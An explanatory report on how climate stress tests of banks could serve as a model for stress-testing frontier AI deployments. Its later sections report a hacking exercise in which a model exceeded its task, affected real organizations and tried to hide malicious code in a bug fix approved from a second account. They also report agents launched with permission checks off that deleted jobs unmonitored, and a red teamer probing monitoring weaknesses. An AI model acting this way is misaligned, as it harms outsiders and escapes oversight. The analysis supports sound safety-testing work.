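# Climate stress tests of financial portfolios as a model for stress-testing frontier AI before release

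## What stress tests are, and how the idea reached climate risk and AI

A stress test estimates how a firm, portfolio or system would fare under a stated set of adverse conditions. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that check whether banks and insurers can meet their obligations, have relied on such tests since the financial crisis of 2007–09. More recently, they have used them to estimate what a bank would lose if governments suddenly made carbon expensive, or if climate change made floods and drought worse. A few writers have suggested that AI regulators could learn from the method, which raises the possibility of testing frontier AI models, the most capable ones, in a similar way before release. Whether that would work depends on how well each part of a stress test applies to AI. The most important question is whether it matters if the adverse conditions are chosen by the company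 that builds the model or by someone else.

To see how a stress test works, suppose a small bank has lent $60 million to home buyers and $40 million to local businesses. These sums are its exposures, the amounts it stands to lose on each group of borrowers. Depositors and other creditors supplied $90 million of the money, and shareholders supplied the other $10 million. The shareholders' money is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Now suppose that in a deep recession, house prices fall by a quarter, unemployment doubles, and the bank loses 5 percent of what it lent to home buyers and 10 percent of what it lent to businesses. Those losses of $3 million and $4 million total $7 million, so the bank narrowly survives with $3 million of capital. A supervisor who wants it to have $5 million left after such a recession would tell it to add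 $2 million of capital now, by selling new shares or holding back dividends.

The imagined recession is the scenario, a hypothetical but coherent course of events that serves as the input to the test. It is not a forecast, as the Toronto Centre's *Introduction for Supervisors to Scenarios and Stress Tests of Climate Change Risks* (2023) points out, and nobody has to believe that the recession is coming. A scenario is coherent because several things go wrong together and for a reason, whereas in a simpler exercise called sensitivity analysis, the tester may change a single number, such as an interest rate, and leave everything else alone.

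### The American test of 2009

By the autumn of 2008 investors had lost confidence in the large American banks. The banks' links to bad mortgages were so tangled that many banks could not credibly estimate their likely losses. Investors assumed the worst and share prices fell, which made it even harder for the banks to raise money. Michael Barr was at the US Treasury at the time and later became a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He described what happened next in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

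The authorities picked the 19 institutions they thought mattered most to the financial system. They wrote a scenario with a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, including a further severe fall in house prices, because housing was investors' main fear. Supervisors then built models that gave a range of loss rates for each category of loan and repeatedly discussed the banks' particular exposures with them. From this they worked out how much capital each bank would need to take the losses and keep lending. In May 2009 they published the results bank by bank, and they also disclosed the scenario and the basic method. Ten of the 19 had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of those ten found private money within the six months allowed.

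Bank shares recovered, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. It is hard to say how much of this the test achieved by itself, because the government had also guaranteed bank funding and had public money ready. Barr gives that backstop a large part of the credit. But the test also included something the banks could not provide themselves, a review by supervisors of their data and modeling assumptions, and Barr thinks this review helped make the loss estimates credible.

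The older measures of bank strength had done badly by comparison. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), recalls that neither of the two standard capital ratios showed even a mild warning sign in 2007. Greg Feldberg (2024), who was a Federal Reserve analyst during the 2009 test, told Congress that the test was "a revelation and a revolution" in bank supervision. Until then, supervisors had mostly examined a bank's balance sheet as it stood on a given day, and the test gave them a way to look ahead as well.

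The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 turned the emergency measure into a yearly test, and from 2011 the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plan to pay out money to its shareholders if the bank did poorly. Since 2020 the result has fed directly into each large bank's capital requirement. By Barr's figures, large American banks' capital has risen from roughly 5 percent of their risk-weighted assets to 12 percent or more. New international rules contributed to the increase, though Schuermann considers stress testing the biggest cause in the United States.

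### From recessions to the climate

Climate change can cost a bank money in two ways. Transition risk is the risk of financial loss from the move to a low-carbon economy. If a government phases out coal power, some coal mines lose their value, and a bank that lent to them may lose its money. Physical risk is the risk of loss from the effects of warming, such as floods, drought and heat. In 2017, Hurricane Maria cost the small country of Dominica more than 200 percent of its yearly output, according to *Assessing Climate-Change Risk by Stress Testing for Financial Resilience* (Adrian, Morsink and Schumacher, 2020), a piece for the International Monetary Fund.

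A firm can be hit by both risks. The Toronto Centre points out that it can face harsh emissions cuts at home while other countries do nothing, and then suffer the extreme weather as well. Losses can also shift from one type of firm to another. If insurers stop covering houses on an exposed coast, the banks that hold the mortgages could lose money in the next storm.

Central banks and supervisors took this up together through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), which publishes common climate scenarios. According to the NGFS, eight of them founded it in Paris in December 2017. Under its *Charter of the Central Banks and Supervisors Network* (2026), they cooperate voluntarily, and each authority decides whether to run a test.

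In an early Dutch test, Vermeulen, Schets and colleagues (2018) calculated for the country's central bank what Dutch banks, insurers and pension funds would lose in four disruptive scenarios, each playing out within five years. They reported the results in *An energy transition risk stress test for the financial system*. In a French pilot from July 2020 to April 2021, 9 banking groups and 15 insurance groups estimated their own losses up to 2050 under scenarios set by their supervisor, the ACPR, which published the results in *A first assessment of financial risks stemming from climate change* (2021).

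### What sets a climate test apart

Ordinary bank stress tests rely on history. The Federal Reserve calibrates the models behind its scenarios on historical data, which include many recessions. But there is no precedent for the late transition in the French pilot, where the world carbon price rises from $14 a ton in 2030 to $704 in 2050. Insurers do have long records of floods and storms, and they traditionally base their catastrophe models on past events, but the Toronto Centre warns that such models can significantly underestimate losses in a warmer world.

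The horizon differs as well. Schuermann's paper for the Systemic Risk Centre gives nine quarters for the Federal Reserve's test, three years for the European Central Bank's and five for the Bank of England's. The French pilot covered thirty years, and some of the usual rules did not work over that period. European bank tests assume that when a loan in default reaches the end of its term, another defaulted loan takes its place. This does little harm over three years, but the ACPR found that over thirty it builds up an artificial stock of bad loans. Because no bank would keep the same customers for three decades, the ACPR also froze the participants' holdings only until 2025 and let them plan changes after that. Climate tests can use shorter horizons, though. Vermeulen and colleagues kept to five years so that their results would matter to people making decisions at the time.

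Vermeulen and colleagues also could not assign probabilities to their scenarios. They wanted scenarios that were "severe but plausible", which means that each is unlikely to happen, but how unlikely depends on laws that parliaments have yet to pass and technologies that may not arrive. Many different transitions are conceivable, and there is no good way to rank them. Recession scenarios do not come with exact odds either, but a tester can at least count how often unemployment has reached 10 percent.

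Partly for these reasons, most climate tests have been exploratory exercises, which supervisors run to learn about a risk, with no pass mark and no direct capital requirement. *Stress-testing banks for climate change risk*, a 2021 comparison by Baudino and Svoronos for the Bank for International Settlements, describes the early tests this way. The French pilot was voluntary and had no regulatory purpose. The ACPR found that French institutions had a "moderate" exposure, but the pilot's scenarios were mild in one respect, with slower growth but no recession.

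The pilot did clearly show how much the banks did not know. Only two institutions could estimate how a loss of insurance cover would affect their loans, mainly because banks had trouble establishing where the buildings and businesses behind those loans were. Insurance Journal (2021), reporting on Baudino and Svoronos's comparison, listed the same gap among the main obstacles. Because the exercise was exploratory, the missing figures could be reported as a finding, whereas a test with a pass mark would have required treating them as a failure or making them up.

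Regulators also use exploratory exercises for risks other than climate. The Bank of England introduced one in 2015, and the Federal Reserve added two exploratory scenarios in 2024. In ordinary bank testing, these exercises accompany a main test that has consequences for capital, but the French pilot had no such main test.

### AI models before release

A frontier AI model goes through a good deal of testing before its public release. These tests are usually called evaluations, and they include benchmarking, red-teaming and audits, according to a definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report quoted in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*. In benchmarking, testers score the model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, they try to provoke it into harmful behavior, as an attacker might. An audit checks the evidence or the procedures, and is often done by someone from outside. The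 developer, the company that builds and releases the model, typically wants to know what the model could help a malicious person do, such as break into a computer network, and whether it might misbehave unprompted, for example by deceiving its users. Developers run many of these tests themselves. They sometimes give a government institute or an independent evaluator early access, and they commonly publish a summary of the results when they release the model.

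Some of this, especially red-teaming, already resembles stress testing. But a benchmark score describes only the model, while a bank stress test follows a whole institution through a series of adverse events. The equivalent of the institution in AI would be the deployment, which is the model together with its users, tools, permissions, safeguards and monitoring. One could ask, for instance, how a deployment would hold up if skilled attackers targeted it the same week its monitoring failed.

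For that kind of question, the climate tests are a closer comparison than the recession tests. A new model has no history of use, and its predecessors' record may understate the danger because they were less capable, much as old flood records do. Probabilities are missing too. How often skilled people will try to misuse an ability that no earlier model had depends on what attackers, customers and governments decide, just as the carbon price depends on parliaments. Since nobody has yet shown what level of loss an AI deployment ought to withstand, early tests would probably have to be exploratory.

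The long horizon of climate stress tests fits AI less well. Companies replace AI models within months or a few years, so a thirty-year scenario for one of them would be absurd. But long horizons are difficult for bank tests because the bank changes over the period, and a deployed AI system also changes, much sooner. Users find new uses for it, and the developer adds tools or widens permissions. A description of the deployment on release day may be badly out of date within a year.

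The climate exercises are also a poor guide to enforcement, because their results have had so few consequences. The guide for that has to be the ordinary bank tests, which are where the existing proposals start.

Kathryn Judge wrote a case study of bank stress tests for Microsoft Research in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Judge describes the usual arrangement, in which the regulator provides the scenarios, the bank provides its data, and the regulator's own model produces the result. Banks also run internal tests, from which the regulator learns how well they manage their own risks. Judge mainly argues that a test's value depends on the circumstances. In 2009 regulators could base their scenario on hardships that were already happening, and they dared to make it rigorous because public money was available for banks that did badly. A regulator with no means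 of dealing with bad news has a reason not to look for it. This seems the most useful part of Judge's account for AI, because it is far from clear what a government would do if it learned that a model already in wide use was unsafe.

The study is one of eight that Microsoft commissioned, on fields from civil aviation to pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's overview of the series, which has the same title, draws lessons for AI from all eight. It recommends that testers define exactly what they measure, follow common standards, and produce results that people can interpret. It also recommends testing whole systems as well as bare models, because some risks become visible only once the use is known. The overview groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may serve more to provide insight into risk than to trigger enforcement. That is accurate for the French climate pilot but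 odd for the American bank tests, which directly affect capital requirements. It also fits poorly with Judge's own account, in which a bank that does badly usually has to increase its capital. Microsoft sells AI systems, so it has a stake in how strict AI tests become.

The other proposal is a case study by Nathan Barnard on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Barnard also discussed on a podcast hosted by Aaron. Barnard thinks AI could use a regulator built like a central bank, with technical experts on its staff and enough independence from the government to act fast in a crisis. Barnard also observes that all the central banks that matter adopted quite stringent tests after the financial crisis, even though banks move business to places with lighter rules, which gave each country a reason to go easy on its own banks. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that countries will compete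 to have the weakest AI rules, but central banks had just seen a crisis spread across borders, and AI regulators have had no equivalent experience.

Barnard calls the comparison "not terribly weak" and sees it as useful mostly for understanding how complex regulation works at all. He concedes that such a regulator might not help if AI began to improve itself rapidly and out of control. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI testing based on the climate tests.

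## How a climate stress test turns a scenario into losses

A climate scenario describes events, such as a new law or a flood, that do not appear in a bank's accounts, so the tester needs a chain of calculations to turn them into a loss in euros. In a transition scenario, climate policy raises the carbon price, which changes each industry's output, then its firms' profits, and then the chance that those firms stop repaying their loans. A physical scenario starts with damage instead of a carbon price. Each step needs its own model, and an error in an early step carries through to the final figure.

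### From a policy or a flood to a bad loan

Testers usually represent a government's climate policies as a carbon price, the cost of emitting one ton of carbon dioxide, even if the real policy would be a ban or an efficiency standard. In the late-action scenario of the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), the price stays at about $30 a ton until 2030 and then rises to more than $1,000 in 2050.

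A carbon price hurts some industries much more than others, so testers project output industry by industry. In the three-year transition scenario of the European Central Bank's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), mining and quarrying ends up around 30 percent smaller than in the baseline, the path that economists expected without the shock. The European Union's economy as a whole still grows, by 7.4 percent instead of 10.5 percent.

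The next step is to estimate how the scenario changes borrowers' profits. Suppose a cement maker has an operating profit of €10 million a year, pays €4 million of that in interest, and emits 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If the carbon price rises by €100 a ton, its costs rise by €10 million. If it can raise its prices enough to recover 70 percent of that without losing sales, its profit falls to €7 million and it can still pay its interest. If it can recover only 30 percent, its profit falls to €3 million, which is too little to cover the interest. The tester's guess about what customers will pay therefore matters as much as the carbon price. The Bank of England listed estimating this properly as good practice for banks.

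The tester uses each borrower's profits and debts to estimate its probability of default, the chance that it fails to repay within a given period, usually a year. Most of the evidence for this step comes from firms that failed for ordinary reasons.

Weather can enter the calculation at two points. In the ECB's drought and heat scenario, outdoor workers get less done, so output falls in farming and construction, and the rest of the calculation is much the same as for a carbon price. A flood also damages the collateral, the property a bank can sell if the borrower stops paying. The bank then recovers less from a default, even if the flood makes default no more likely.

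### The loss formula

The last step combines three numbers:

expected loss = exposure × probability of default × share lost on default

The exposure is the amount the borrower owes. The share lost on default, which bankers call loss given default, is the fraction of that amount the bank never recovers, even after selling the collateral. The formula gives an average over many loans. A single firm either defaults or does not, but a bank with thousands of borrowers can expect its losses in a normal year to be near that average.

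Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to high-carbon firms and €90 billion to other firms, and a scenario raises the default probability of both groups.

| | High-carbon firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | €10 billion | €90 billion |
| Yearly default probability before | 2% | 1% |
| Yearly default probability in the scenario | 5% | 1.2% |
| Share lost on default | 40% | 40% |
| Expected loss before | €80 million | €360 million |
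| Expected loss in the scenario | €200 million | €432 million |
| Extra loss | €120 million | €72 million |

The bank loses an extra €192 million a year. The high-carbon firms account for a tenth of the loans but more than 60 percent of the extra loss. The bank has lent the other firms so much that they add €72 million, even though their default probability rises by only a fifth of a percentage point. That small rise comes from the wider economy, for instance from customers who have less to spend after paying their energy bills. A bank that looked only at the carbon costs of its heaviest emitters would miss this part of the loss.

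Floods mostly change the third number. The ECB divided Europe into areas of minor, low, medium and high flood risk and assumed that homes there would lose 4, 10, 19 and 45 percent of their value. For example, a bank might hold a €200,000 mortgage on a house worth €250,000. If the house loses 19 percent of its value or less, it is still worth at least €202,500, so the bank can recover the whole loan if the owner defaults, ignoring the costs of a sale. If it loses 45 percent, it is worth €137,500, and a default costs the bank €62,500, or 31 percent of the loan. Banks' projections should therefore differ sharply between medium-risk and high-risk areas. The ECB found that they often did not, which suggests that the banks had applied the flood rather crudely.

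### Thirty years with the same loans

Over a single year it hardly matters whether the bank changes its lending. Over 30 years it can matter more than the scenario.

The simplest assumption is a static balance sheet, which means the bank's holdings do not change during the scenario. When a coal mining company repays its loan, the bank makes a similar one. If the higher default rates in the example last for the whole scenario, the €10 billion of high-carbon loans cost the bank an extra €120 million every year, or €3.6 billion in total.

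With a dynamic balance sheet, the bank can adjust its lending. Suppose it cuts its high-carbon lending steadily to nothing over the 30 years and lends the money to other firms instead. Its high-carbon loans average about €5 billion over the period, and the extra loss on them is about €1.8 billion. The money it has moved adds roughly €0.1 billion in losses, because the other firms have also become slightly riskier. The bank has nearly halved the loss on this part of its lending, with the same carbon price and default rates as before.

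The Bank of England held its participants' balance sheets fixed at their end-2020 levels. This made the results easier to interpret and separated the risks firms already carried from whatever they might do about them later. The Bank acknowledged that this choice probably increased the losses.

The Bank of England also noticed an effect in the other direction. Its participants did not replace loans that went bad, so the riskiest borrowers dropped out early and the remaining ones looked safer over time. In a pool of credit-card customers, for example, a tenth might have a 20 percent chance of defaulting each year and the rest a 1 percent chance. In the first year, 2.9 percent of the pool defaults. After ten years nearly all the risky customers have gone, and the rate is about 1.2 percent, even if the economy has not improved. The Bank found this effect especially strong in consumer credit.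 A fixed balance sheet can therefore make the later decades look too mild, so it is not simply the cautious choice.

The ECB allowed dynamic balance sheets in its own 30-year scenarios, and some of the results were strange. Banks said they would cut lending to the most polluting industries, and they planned the deepest cuts for the scenario in which governments adopt no new climate policies. Their exposure to electricity and energy companies ended up 50 percent lower in that scenario than in an orderly transition. Because the banks assumed they would have left in time, their projected losses in some polluting industries were lower with no new policies than with an orderly transition.

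A dynamic balance sheet is more realistic, but it lets the tested bank decide part of its own result. The bank says how fast it will leave an industry, and the calculation assumes that another lender will take its place. The ECB found that banks reported much the same strategy for every scenario, which makes their plans harder to trust.

### Who does the calculation

In a top-down test, the supervisor calculates the losses with its own models. The Dutch test of 2018 worked this way, and so did a test that ECB staff published in 2021. According to *ECB economy-wide climate stress-test* (Parisi, 2022), the staff collected climate and financial data on millions of companies that had borrowed from euro area banks or issued securities the banks held. They then modeled how climate shocks over 30 years would affect the companies' finances, and through them the banks.

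In a bottom-up test, each bank calculates its losses from its own records. Supervisors usually prescribe the scenario and the rules so that results can be compared across banks, which makes the exercise a constrained bottom-up test. The French pilot, the ECB's 2022 test and the Bank of England's exercise were all constrained bottom-up tests.

Some supervisors use both methods for different purposes. The Czech National Bank (CNB) runs top-down tests of the whole banking sector and publishes the results twice a year, according to its *Banking sector* page. When it reviews an individual bank's capital, it also looks at a test the bank has run itself using the CNB's scenarios and method.

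A top-down test puts every bank through the same model, so a difference between two banks reflects their loans rather than how optimistic each bank is. The supervisor can also rerun the test with a new scenario without asking dozens of banks to start again. But the supervisor usually knows less than the bank does about any particular borrower. A bank can ask a steelmaker whether it has a credible plan to cut its emissions, and the Bank of England wanted its participants to have such conversations with their large customers. It let them use a range of approaches so that they would build their own skills, and their estimates varied widely as a result.

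Banks kept a lot of control over the results of the ECB's test, even though the ECB wrote the scenarios. Most banks added a few climate variables, often only the carbon price, to models they already had. About a tenth of the banks that made projections used no climate variables, so their projected losses depended entirely on ordinary economic figures such as growth. Many of the banks' models could not respond to what was new in the scenarios. In the 30-year scenarios, for example, default probabilities in most industries barely differed between an orderly and a disorderly transition, although the ECB had specified very different paths for those industries.

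Supervisors can try to correct this by checking the answers. The ECB compared each bank's submission with those of similar banks and with its own alternative estimates, then questioned the banks in three rounds. It sometimes made banks change their inputs. But it did not adjust the final loss figures itself, although it does so in its regular tests, because it regarded the exercise as a chance for everyone to learn.

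### The European Central Bank's test of 2022

The ECB's test covered 104 banks and had three modules. The first was a questionnaire about how each bank tested itself for climate risk. Around 60 percent did not yet have a well-integrated framework for this testing. Of the banks that did, only 19 percent used it when deciding whether to grant a loan, and most had it checked by the same department that built it.

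For the second module, banks reported how much of their income came from 22 industries with high emissions, and they gave emissions figures for their 15 largest customers in each. On average, the 22 industries supplied more than 60 percent of the interest that banks earned from companies. That share partly reflects how broad the list is. It includes construction, real estate, and wholesale and retail trade, and the 22 industries make up about 54 percent of the EU economy. The industries with very high emissions relative to their revenue supplied 21 percent of the reported income. Many companies did not publish their emissions, so banks had to estimate them, and different banks sometimes reported very different figures for the same company.

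Only the third module was a stress test in the strict sense, and the ECB limited it to 41 of the more advanced banks. They made projections for several scenarios:

- In the short-term transition scenario, the carbon price jumps over the three years from 2022 to 2024. The ECB took a path in which governments delay climate policy and then rush it, and moved the price rise forward. The balance sheet was static.
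- Three 30-year scenarios follow an orderly transition, a disorderly one in which new policies start only in 2030, and a "hot house world" in which governments add no new policies. For these, banks could change their balance sheets.
- In the flood scenario, severe floods hit the whole of Europe on January 1, 2022, and banks projected their losses over one year.
- The drought and heat scenario starts on the same day and also lasts one year. The ECB admitted that January is an odd time for a heatwave, but the date let banks start from their year-end accounts.

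In the short-term transition scenario, loan losses over the three years rose by about 73 basis points (0.73 percentage points) compared with the baseline. The ECB measured these losses as a share of the banks' risk-weighted loans. Cumulative losses exceeded 200 basis points in the worst-hit industries, including oil refining, mining and land transport. The banks also reported a very small fall in the value of the securities they traded, partly because they had hedged, but the shocks to market prices were too mild to test those hedges very hard.

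In the flood scenario, high- and medium-risk areas accounted for about half of the losses but only 31 percent of the lending, so a bank's result depended heavily on where its borrowers were.

The ECB estimated that the short-term transition, the floods, and the drought and heat would together cause about €70 billion in losses for the 41 banks. It warned that this figure significantly understated the risk. The scenarios contained no recession, the banks' data and models were still rudimentary, and supervisors had not adjusted the results. The test also covered only about a third of the banks' total exposures. Multiplying €70 billion by three would not correct for this, because some of the missing exposures were of other kinds, which a carbon price or a flood might affect quite differently.

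Some omissions made the losses look larger. Fewer than a quarter of the banks accounted for private insurance in their flood projections. Most left insurance and government disaster relief out of their drought projections, so the ECB thought the drought losses were probably too high. It still considered the total too low, which seems right given that two-thirds of the exposures were missing.

The 30-year results are much weaker evidence. As expected, banks projected lower losses in an orderly transition than in the other two scenarios, but the differences were tiny. They hardly distinguished between a disorderly transition and no transition. Some banks projected large losses in the first decade and then almost no change, whatever the scenario. The ECB recommended reading these figures only as a sign of "the direction of travel".

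### The Bank of England's exercise

The Bank of England's exercise, launched in 2021, involved seven large banks and building societies as well as life and general insurers. Its three scenarios each cover 30 years. Under early action, the carbon price rises gradually from about $30 a ton at the end of 2020 to just under $900 in 2050. Under late action, governments wait ten years and then have to move much faster. Under no additional action, the carbon price does not rise, and the world is 3.3°C warmer in 2050 than before industrialization. Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, so the Bank moved it forward to fit the test.

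Banks' losses were highest under late action, which more than doubled their loan losses, adding about £110 billion over the 30 years. These extra losses were 30 percent higher than those under early action. About 40 percent of them fell in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9 billion a year, compared with an average of less than £4 billion a year over the whole period.

The timing matters because a bank can cover moderate losses from its yearly profits, and its capital shrinks only when losses exceed those profits. Averaged across firms and scenarios, the projected losses were equivalent to losing around 10 to 15 percent of annual profits. The Bank of England concluded that firms could bear the cost of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital, though they would be less able to absorb other shocks.

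Only part of the £110 billion comes directly from the carbon price. The late-action scenario also includes a short recession in which British unemployment reaches 8.5 percent and house prices fall, so many of the losses are on mortgages. Losses on business loans were concentrated much as in the example of the €100 billion bank. The sectors most affected by the transition accounted for about 14 percent of the banks' corporate exposures but about a third of their corporate losses.

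For insurers, no additional action was the worst scenario. Their investments lost 15 percent of their value, compared with 11 percent under late action and 8 percent under early action. One reason their results differed from the banks' is that the two groups measured different things. Banks counted loans that had gone bad by 2050. Insurers estimated the market value of their shares and bonds, and a share price in 2050 already reflects the damage that investors expect afterward. The banks' figures leave out losses after 2050, which are large in a scenario where warming continues.

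The banks probably also underestimated their losses from warming before 2050. Staff at the Bank of England calculated that correcting some gaps in the banks' models could raise corporate losses in the no-additional-action scenario by 40 percent, which would make the banks' total losses about the same as in the late-action scenario. The banks' finding that they would lose more from a late transition than from no transition may therefore depend on those gaps.

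### What has changed since

The most recent European results came out in November 2025. *Integrating climate risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Abbondanza, Caccavaio and colleagues, 2025) added climate shocks to the regular bank test that the European Banking Authority (EBA) had run that year. Central bank staff calculated the results top-down, without requiring new climate projections from the banks.

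The largest change from 2022 is that the climate shocks now hit an economy already in a deep recession. The horizon is only three years, from 2025 to 2027. The test also measures the change in the banks' capital ratio (their shareholders' capital as a share of their risk-weighted assets), whereas the 2022 test did not estimate lost capital.

The transition part of the calculation also reaches default by a different route. Abbondanza and colleagues start from the emission cuts that countries have pledged, which imply that firms will use less coal and gas and more renewable energy. Firms borrow to invest in the switch and repay the loans over ten years, so their debts rise and their profits fall. The researchers count a firm as failed if, for two years in a row, its interest bill is larger than its cash and it owes more than it owns. They use past data to estimate how the share of failed firms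 in an industry depends on debt and profitability, then project default probabilities from that estimate.

On average, firms' default probability rose by 50 percent over the three years. In the industries that use the most energy, the median rise was 91 percent, so a 2 percent chance of default would become almost 4 percent. The extra loan losses lowered the banks' capital ratio by 74 basis points, on top of the damage from the recession. Losses were largest at the banks that had lent the most to energy-intensive industries.

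The method has the usual weakness of a top-down test, because it divides each industry's energy use among its firms by revenue. Two steelmakers with the same sales therefore get the same energy use, even if one has already replaced its furnaces. The industry average may be about right, but the result doesn't reflect a bank's careful choice of cleaner steelmakers.

The study examined floods in much finer detail than the 2022 test, which had assigned whole regions to one of four risk levels. Across up to 55 real floods, it compared firms in the affected municipalities with firms elsewhere, before and after the flood. In each of the next two quarters, a loan to a firm in an affected municipality was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more likely to go bad, whether or not the water had reached that firm. For six floods, the study also compared firms just inside the flooded area with firms just outside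 it. Being flooded raised the chance that a loan would go bad in the next quarter by 0.7 percentage points, and by up to 2 points in the Valencia flood of 2024.

The estimate of 0.7 points has a standard error about half its size, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. All of these figures include the effect of any government aid that firms received, so they would be too low for a flood after which firms received no aid.

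The study's flood scenario affects 2,786 municipalities. Flooded firms account for 2 percent of the banks' corporate loans, while their neighbors in the same municipalities account for 34 percent. With effects of the size that Abbondanza and colleagues measured, the neighbors would produce more bad loans than the flooded firms because there are so many more of them. A bank that checked only which borrowers were likely to be flooded would miss most of the local damage.

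With the floods and the related economic effects included, the banks' capital ratio fell by 487 basis points, nearly 77 more than in the recession alone. Climate risk thus made the regular test roughly a fifth more severe for the average bank. The effect varied widely, though, and exceeded 200 basis points for 7 percent of banks. The banks that lost the most from floods were mostly not those that did worst in the recession, so an ordinary stress test would not have picked them out.

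The ECB devoted its 2026 exercise to geopolitical risk, but the regular EU-wide bank test will include climate risk in 2027. The EBA published a draft of the method in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *2027 banking stress test to incorporate climate risk for first time*. The test will cover 63 banks with 75 percent of total banking assets and will assess transition risk through their exposures to companies and real estate. Climate will be a separate module with no direct consequences for the banks.

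## What a stress test of an AI deployment would measure

A bank's climate stress test starts from the loans and securities recorded in its accounts. An AI developer has no comparable record of what its product could damage, so a tester must first decide what to test. Testing only the model would miss much of what determines the harm, because the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

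The AI developer Anthropic sells a single model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organizations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A test of the model alone would give both products the same score, but a criminal who stole a Mythos customer's password would probably gain much more than one who signed up for Fable.

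The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) makes the same point more generally. AI systems usually work alongside human operators, procedures, data and physical infrastructure, and what they can do in a test often differs from what they do reliably in real conditions. A stress test should therefore cover the whole deployment.

### From a loan book to a set of uses

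Each part of a climate stress test needs a counterpart in the AI test. The counterparts in this table are this report's own proposal, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

| Climate stress test of a bank | Stress test of an AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Portfolio of loans and securities | Set of uses, such as writing software or answering customers |
| Exposure to each borrower, sector or place | Number of users and the system's permissions in each use |
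| Scenario, such as a carbon price or a flood | Conditions of use, such as a wave of attacks or a failure of monitoring |
| Loss | Harm |
| Capital | Spare capacity to detect and contain harm |

Exposure needs two measures, one for how many people use a system and one for how much the system can do on its own. An assistant that drafts emails for a million people cannot do much by itself if they read each draft before sending it. An agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might have only ten users at a hospital and still be able to delete patient records. A bank can add up its exposures in euros, but there is no obvious way to combine users and permissions into one total, so a tester would have to list each use separately.

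The analogy is weakest in comparing capital to spare capacity. The same capital can cover a loss on a coal mine or a flooded house, but the capacity to deal with harm consists of specific resources, such as staff who read alerts, a way to suspend accounts, and backups of files that an agent might delete. A team that is good at stopping fraud may be no use against a biological threat. Capital also pays for losses that have already happened, but a response team can't make stolen data secret again.

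Still, capacity limits how much trouble a developer can handle, and that is the feature of capital that matters most in a stress test. Anthropic's internal monitoring passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report. A stress test would examine what happens if that number rises to 500. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of such models has to rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident response, and less on pre-release tests. If that is right, the stress test should cover the developer's ability to respond as well as the model's behavior.

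### How this differs from other AI tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much it could contribute to AI research. METR judged the model substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such research. These findings don't show how many people will use the model or what will happen if a safeguard fails.

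Red teamers may attack a developer's safeguards as well as the model itself. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. While red teaming tests whether someone can get past the safeguards, a stress test would assume such a weakness exists and estimate how much harm would follow if many people exploited it at once.

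A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this structure. It divides part of its argument into numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". A stress test could provide evidence for or against one of those claims, much as a bank's stress test may support its argument that it has enough capital.

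Real tests do not always fit one category. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.

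AISI designed this as a capability evaluation, but it revealed more about how the model behaves than about how well it hacks. Red teamers usually want to learn about a model's behavior, although nobody here was trying to provoke the model into attacking outsiders. Anthropic then used the result in its written safety argument and, mainly because of this episode, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

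The exercise was also close to a stress test, because it combined two adverse conditions, an open internet connection and missing safeguards. But it gave no estimate of how often a real deployment would face those conditions, how much of the harm monitoring would catch, or whether anyone could deal with the rest. The figure of 9 in 43 applies only to that exercise under those conditions, so it would make no sense to multiply it by Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

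### Slow changes and sudden shocks

Climate scenarios include both gradual changes, such as a rising carbon price, and single events, such as a flood on a particular day. AI scenarios could also take either form.

Wider permissions are the most likely slow change. A company might let an agent suggest changes to its software, then make them with approval, and then make them without asking. Each step saves time and seems small, so the company may never review the permissions as a whole. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a similar case inside Anthropic. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of other computing jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, so staff found out only because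 the jobs were gone.

Another slow change is a model's spread into new sectors. A model that first helps programmers may later help nurses or bank staff, and the same error can do far more harm there. The developer's pre-release tests may not cover those uses, since customers had not thought of them yet.

For scenarios like these, the tester must decide whether to assume that the deployment stays as it was on release day, much as bank supervisors must decide whether to assume a static balance sheet. That assumption leaves out most of the risk from gradual change. But if the test lets developers assume they will restrict a risky feature in time, they determine part of their own results, as banks did when they planned to leave polluting industries.

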